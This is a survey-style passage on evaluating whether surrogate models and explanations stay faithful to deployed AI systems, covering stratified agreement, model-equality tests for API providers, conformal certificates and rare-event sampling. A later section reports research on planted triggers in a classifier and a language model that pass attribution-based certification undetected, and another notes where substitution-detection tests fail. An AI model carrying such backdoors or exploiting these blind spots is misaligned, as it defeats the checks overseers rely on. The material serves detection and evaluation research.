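A surrogate that is robust to new inputs can still become inaccurate when the developer changes the system. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) addresses this problem for explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been higher". It requires the statement to remain true for at least a chosen share of the allowed changes to the model, with a stated confidence. A worst-case guarantee requires the statement to remain true for every allowed change, which the paper argues may be too strict in practice.

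The weaker guarantee depends on how the evaluator samples possible changes, and real updates are seldom random. A developer might retrain a vehicle specifically to change how it reacts to people, and that update could be in the small share of changes for which the explanation fails.

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) include a check that can respond to updates. They use a cheap language model as a surrogate for an expensive one, because a single LIME explanation may take 1,000 queries. Before using the cheap model on a task, they test whether its explanations are at least 90% as faithful as the expensive model's. Then, for each new input, they check that both models give the same answer. The resulting explanations were more than 90% as faithful as the expensive model's, at about 11% of the cost.

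If the provider updates the expensive model, the test for the whole task goes out of date. The check on each input still works if it queries the current version, so it will catch changed answers. It will miss cases where the answer stays the same but the new model relies on different parts of the input. The user would have to repeat the whole-task test on each new version to find those cases.

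## How to measure whether a surrogate matches the deployed system

Researchers often summarise a surrogate with one or two averages. Qian and colleagues give one action-agreement figure for each combination of surrogate, training algorithm and environment. *ORCAID* (2026), which extracts rules from policies with continuous actions, reports the surrogate's reward as a share of the policy's and the mean squared difference between their actions on test data. Such averages help to compare extraction methods, but the warehouse surrogate that never brakes would do well on all of them. An evaluation that could expose it needs more steps:

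1. Fix the exact system, including its version and settings.
2. State the claim that the surrogate has to support.
3. Name the distributions of inputs that the claim covers.
4. Divide those inputs into strata by how critical and how unfamiliar they are.
5. Measure agreement in each stratum, with a confidence limit and a trivial baseline.
6. Weight the disagreements by their consequences.
7. Report the worst stratum beside the average.

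### Fixing the system

A company that runs its own network can record the exact weights and settings it tested, but someone who uses a language model through a provider's interface has to infer from its answers whether it has changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent their one-letter prompt to 189 such services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They had no list of real changes to check against, and none of the four providers they contacted gave details. At GPT-4.1 prices, the test costs about 14 cents a year per service, so an evaluator could run it continuously and repeat the fidelity measurements after each suspected change. The test doesn't show whether the provider changed the model or only the software and hardware that run it.

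Model-equality tests compare whole answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether answers from a service and from a reference copy of the model come from the same distribution. With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical distortion about three times in four. Of 31 commercial services for Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed in distribution from those of Meta's published weights.

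A test that finds no difference is weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that this result does not certify the model, because the test covers only the evaluated samples. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test had less than 20% power against a smaller model with weights stored at lower precision. Two services running the same model could also look quite different because they used different software.

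The evaluator therefore has to decide which differences count. *API-TAIL* (2026) defines "the same model" as a set of legitimate configurations that can differ in temperature, repetition penalty and default system prompt. It measures how unlikely each answer is under a local copy of the advertised model, fits one temperature to the whole batch to absorb legitimate differences, and counts the answers that still look very unusual. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that ran the advertised model. When 10% of the answers came from a different model, a test with 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

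With the same legitimate configurations allowed, the test by Gao and colleagues never detected the 10% substitution in the settings compared. Neither did a second test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes as ranking each answer from the service against about 100 answers from a local model. But API-TAIL also failed completely, even with 400 requests, in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform.

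Such a substitution has a limited effect on average fidelity. If a surrogate disagrees with the advertised model on 2% of requests and the provider sends a random tenth of requests to the substitute, disagreement can rise to at most 11.8% (0.9 × 2% + 10%). But if the provider chooses requests by type, the substitute could answer every request in one stratum.

### Choosing the claim and the inputs

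To be usable, a claim that a surrogate matches the deployed system must include the conditions it covers and the error it allows. One such claim is that when a person is in the vehicle's path in this warehouse, the surrogate chooses the system's action at least 97% of the time. Testing this claim requires states where a person is in the path, while testing a claim about average delivery times requires ordinary episodes.

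Burger recommends specifying the input distribution before scoring the surrogate, then scoring it on observations that weren't used to fit it. In his experiments with census data, adding random noise to five numerical features of real records produced impossible records about 73% of the time, mostly because capital gains or losses became negative. For someone with neither gains nor losses, the noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three quarters of the samples. Noise that preserved the correlations between features was no better, but resampling similar real records produced no impossible values. A score based mostly on impossible records is weak evidence of how well the surrogate matches the deployed system on real applicants, though hypothetical inputs are appropriate for claims about hypothetical cases.

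The evaluator can identify critical states from known hazards and simulated costs, and unfamiliar states from the data used to fit the surrogate. It is best to fix the strata before looking at the disagreements. Otherwise, someone could hide a stratum full of failures by merging it with a larger one where the surrogate does well.

### Measuring agreement in each stratum

The overall disagreement rate is an average of the rates in the strata, weighted by how often each stratum occurs:

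D = Σₖ wₖ Dₖ

Here wₖ is the share of inputs in stratum k, and Dₖ is the disagreement rate within it. For the surrogate that never brakes, the stratum "person in the path" has a disagreement rate of 1 but makes up only one step in 200,000. Suppose the share of episodes with a person in the path rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The stratum then makes up one step in 2,000, so the surrogate agrees with the system on 99.95% of steps, although it fails to brake in one episode in ten.

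Testing the critical stratum separately exposes this fault. But if a better surrogate shows no disagreement in 100 independently sampled critical cases, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the disagreement rate there is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 30 times as many cases. A hundred consecutive camera frames of one person crossing an aisle do not count as 100 cases, because they are nearly identical.

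The limit is also looser when the evaluator wants confidence in many strata at once. For 95% confidence in 20 limits together, a simple correction requires 99.75% confidence in each. A hundred cases without a disagreement then give a limit of 5.8%.

The table shows a hypothetical evaluation of a surrogate that usually brakes. The company plans to open a loading bay where people often walk, and the evaluator has created test cases for the bay in a simulator. The baseline is the rule "always drive on".

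| Stratum | Surrogate disagrees | 95% upper limit | Baseline disagrees | Steps per million now | Steps per million with the bay open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step, aisles | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 1.0% | 10% | 989,995 | 799,500 |
| Ordinary step, loading bay | 40 of 500 (8%) | 10.3% | 10% | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Person ahead, aisles | 0 of 100 (0%) | 3.0% | 100% | 4 | 300 |
| Person ahead, loading bay | 30 of 100 (30%) | 38% | 100% | 1 | 200 |

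The surrogate agrees with the system on 99.4% of all steps but on only 70% of the steps in the worst stratum. On ordinary steps in the loading bay, it agrees 92% of the time, compared with 90% for a baseline that always drives on. When a person is ahead, always braking would match the system perfectly, so the evaluator should also test near misses, such as a person standing safely beside the path.

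Suppose an ordinary disagreement lowers reward by 0.01 and a failure to brake lowers it by 20. With the bay open, a million steps would include about 20,000 ordinary disagreements, which lower reward by 200 in total, and 60 failures to brake, which lower it by 1,200. The failures to brake make up 0.3% of the disagreements but account for 86% of the lost reward.

The stratum with no observed disagreements could still, at its upper limit, add about nine failures to brake, costing 177, almost as much as all the ordinary disagreements together. Testing that stratum more would therefore be more useful than testing more ordinary steps in the aisles.

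An evaluation should report the weighted cost alongside the agreement rates, not instead of them. Burger recommends reporting different diagnostics separately, because combining them requires judgments that depend on the application. Deciding how heavily to weight hitting a person is clearly one such judgment.

### Estimating fidelity under new conditions

If the disagreement rates within the strata stay the same, an evaluator can estimate fidelity after a shift by replacing the old frequencies with the new ones:

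D′ = Σₖ w′ₖ Dₖ

With the bay open, the surrogate and the deployed system disagree on about 20,000 of every million steps, so agreement falls from 99.4% to 98.0%. The evaluator needs only the new frequencies to calculate this.

The same idea applies to individual cases. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the general identity, in which samples come from one distribution, q, and the evaluator wants the probability of an event A under another, p:

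P(A) = E[ 1{x in A} · p(x) / q(x) ], with x drawn from q

Each case gets a weight proportional to its probability under p divided by its probability under q. This weighting fails if some cases that matter can occur under p but never under q, because no sample from q will include them.

Reweighting also fails when behaviour inside a stratum changes. Suppose all the tests with a person in an aisle took place in good light. The company then adds a night shift, so half of the encounters are now in dim light, and the surrogate fails to brake in 40% of those. The true disagreement rate in the stratum is now 20%, but the reweighted estimate is still zero. Checking 20 fresh encounters at random would probably reveal the problem, since the chance of finding at least one disagreement is 99%.

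Some new states may fit none of the tested strata. An evaluator can then report a range by assuming complete agreement in those states for the lower end and complete disagreement for the upper end. If these states make up 5% of the new distribution and the estimate for the rest is 2%, overall disagreement lies between 1.9% and 6.9%, apart from sampling error. The range for the critical states alone could be as wide as 0 to 100%.

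### Testing whether a surrogate is specific to the deployed policy

A surrogate with high fidelity to the deployed policy may still describe only what every policy from the same training process does. To check for this, a developer can train sibling policies from other seeds and compare the surrogate's agreement with the deployed policy to its agreement with each sibling. This proposed test is an inference from the evidence on near-equal policies, not an established method.

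Let f be the deployed policy, h a sibling and g the surrogate. Wherever f and h choose the same action, g agrees with both or with neither, so those states cancel out of the comparison:

F(g, f) − F(g, h) = P(g = f and f ≠ h) − P(g = h and f ≠ h)

Only the states where the two policies differ affect the result. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, two seeds gave different answers to 5.2% of the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, or 520 out of 10,000. Suppose a surrogate matches the deployed model on 300 of these and the sibling on 220. Its overall agreement with the two models differs by only 0.8 percentage points, but 520 fair coin tosses would split this unevenly only about once in 2,000 tries. The surrogate has therefore captured something specific to the deployed model.

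If the split were 260 to 260, the surrogate would describe what the siblings share. It could still be accurate about the deployed model wherever the siblings agree, and it could help a company plan for a retrained replacement. But it could not be used to explain why this version refused an applicant whom its sibling would have accepted.

The result depends on how the siblings differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared models fine-tuned from the same base model but with different starting weights in the last layer, data orders or subsets of the data. Models that differed only in data order or subset agreed almost as much on shifted data as on familiar data. A surrogate could score about the same against all of them simply because they hardly differed.

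Siblings from light fine-tuning can also be more alike than their accuracy suggests. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites evidence that independently trained copies disagree about as often as they make errors on test data, but the BoolQ models disagreed only about a third as often as they were wrong. A developer should therefore vary everything that the real training process leaves to chance and report how often the siblings disagree in each stratum. The taxi policies behaved identically on five jobs, so the test could show a difference between them only on longer tasks. Outsiders can't run the test unless they can repeat the training.

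### Conformal guarantees and explanation certificates

Conformal prediction uses errors on past cases to bound the error on the next one. Suppose an evaluator measures the difference between the surrogate's steering angle and the system's in 99 cases. If the next case is exchangeable with these, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely, its difference has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the surrogate or the system works.

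The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the permitted 10% of failures could include every critical case. An evaluator can avoid this by calibrating separately on critical cases. With 99 of them, the largest difference observed serves as a 99% limit on the difference in the next critical case.

The guarantee can fail when the distribution shifts. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) reports that a nominal 90% guarantee held for only 41.6% of candidates when the method did not correct for a shift in their distribution. Correcting for it raised the figure to 99.0%, but the corrected method certified only 16.7% of the candidates.

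Corrections of this kind require a limit on how much more common any type of case can become. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) tests shifts with limits of 4, 21 and 33, and uses samples of 10,000 to a million unlabelled cases to estimate other required quantities. With a limit of 21, a group that makes up 1% of cases can grow to at most 21%. In the warehouse, episodes with a person in the path become 100 times as common, which exceeds all three limits.

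Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, extend conformal methods to explanations. Their certificate requires a model's predictions to meet a coverage target and its feature attributions to stay close to a reference profile. They argue that the second condition is necessary because two models can give identical outputs on all the certification data and still behave differently later. In their construction, one feature is always zero during certification. The first model ignores this feature, while the second gives it a large weight. When the feature became nonzero in a simulation, accuracy was 0.82 for the first model and 0.41 for the second.

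Comparing two vehicles in a town without fog has the same problem, because any difference in how they handle fog won't appear. The theorem covers only checks that use the models' outputs on the certification distribution. An evaluator can expose the difference from outputs alone by deliberately activating the unused input, but has to think of trying it.

The certificate measures how close attributions stay to the reference attributions, which Shakhovska and colleagues call fidelity. This differs from surrogate fidelity, because a surrogate that was wrong from the start could keep a perfect score. In one experiment, they planted a rare cue in a text classifier's training messages. Adding the cue to other messages then misled the classifier 88% of the time, compared with 28% without the planted training data, while its validation accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.89. The drift in its attributions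 rose from 0.10 to 0.18, which was a useful warning sign, but it stayed below the paper's certification limit of 0.20, so the attributions would still have passed.

Attributions on clean text showed nothing unusual in a language model with a planted trigger phrase, although the trigger worked almost every time. Shakhovska and colleagues call this a boundary case. Their formal guarantees require exchangeable data or a bounded shift. Outside those conditions, they report measured coverage but do not guarantee it. For one classifier of news messages, coverage fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 in May.

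### Predicting accuracy and disagreement

Other methods estimate performance on unlabeled new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed on familiar inputs and on shifted ones. After a standard transformation of the percentages, plotting one agreement rate against the other often gave a straight line, and nearly the same line related the networks' accuracy on familiar inputs to their accuracy on shifted ones.

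An evaluator can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to predict accuracy. On one set of satellite images, the agreement line predicts 79.8% accuracy after the shift for a network that had 84.1% accuracy before the shift. The line fitted to true accuracies predicts 78.5%.

Where the pattern held, the average error was at most two percentage points. On images of tissue from different hospitals, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line, so an evaluator would know not to use the method there. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement ranked performance well on two shifted image sets even though the networks did not satisfy a calibration condition from earlier theory, so the evidence for the method is mainly empirical. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy labels combined with a misleading cue, such as the colour of a digit, can break the usual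 relationship between accuracy before and after a shift.

Agreement-on-the-line is of limited use for testing a surrogate. It predicts task accuracy, not fidelity to a system, and the matching lines appeared only for neural networks, not for random forests or linear models. An evaluator who has the new inputs and can query the system can measure fidelity without labels by counting how often the surrogate and the system agree.

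Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, try to predict which inputs different models will represent differently. They found each image's 50 nearest neighbours according to several vision models and measured how much the lists overlapped. They then trained a small network to predict the overlap from one model's representation of the image. Predicted overlap correlated with measured overlap at 0.71 to 0.75 on familiar data, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation. The correlations fell to 0.41 to 0.66 on nine other data sets and 0.39 under heavy noise.

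This could help an evaluator choose which inputs to test first. But the predictions become less accurate under the severe shifts where they would be most useful, and two models can have different neighbours for an image and still give it the same label. A predictor of disagreements between a surrogate and its system would also have to be trained on such disagreements, and a standard test may contain very few examples from critical states.

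### Finding rare cases by simulation

Rare-event sampling can estimate how often a critical stratum occurs and supply cases from it. Ordinary sampling may need about a million samples to estimate an event with a probability of one in 100,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reduce this number by shifting sampling toward partial outputs that look likely to lead to the event.

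The method also works for a simulated vehicle. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 episodes, each with a weight of 0.01. Halfway through, only one has a person near the vehicle's path. The evaluator replaces that episode with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0002, and draws 50 episodes from the other 99, giving each a weight of 0.0198. The weights still add up to one. If the person then steps into the path in five of the copies, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0002, or 0.001.

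Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method groups the partial outputs. Poor grouping makes individual estimates vary more, so a single run can still return zero for an event that does occur. The proof applies only to the model that generates the samples, so if the simulator has too few people in it, the estimate will be correct for the simulator but too low for the warehouse. Because the 50 copies share the first half of an episode, the evaluator cannot count them as 50 independent cases when calculating a confidence limit.

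For language models, the method estimates the probability of an event after one fixed prompt. It needs a score that identifies the event, and the version that groups outputs by internal representations also needs access to the model's activations. When Parulekar and Liu's estimates are biased, they are mainly too high for rare events. Overestimates can cause false alarms and misdirect auditing effort, but underestimates are worse for a safety limit because they can hide a real failure.

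### When to decline to extrapolate

How much evidence is enough depends on the original claim. Suppose the company needs the surrogate to miss fewer than 0.1% of the occasions when the system brakes. One hundred cases without a disagreement are too few to establish this, so the report should leave the claim unconfirmed rather than list an error rate of zero. The evaluator should also give no estimate for a stratum without test cases, a stratum where new cases contradict the old rate, or a shift whose size has no known limit.

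A surrogate can also decline to make predictions outside the strata where it passed. This reduces errors but does not remove them. When Shakhovska and colleagues let their classifiers skip the 30% of inputs that looked riskiest, the error rate on the remaining inputs fell from 29% to 23% on one data set and from 32% to 27% on another. The evaluator therefore has to remeasure the surrogate's disagreement with the system on the states where the surrogate still makes predictions, including the critical ones.
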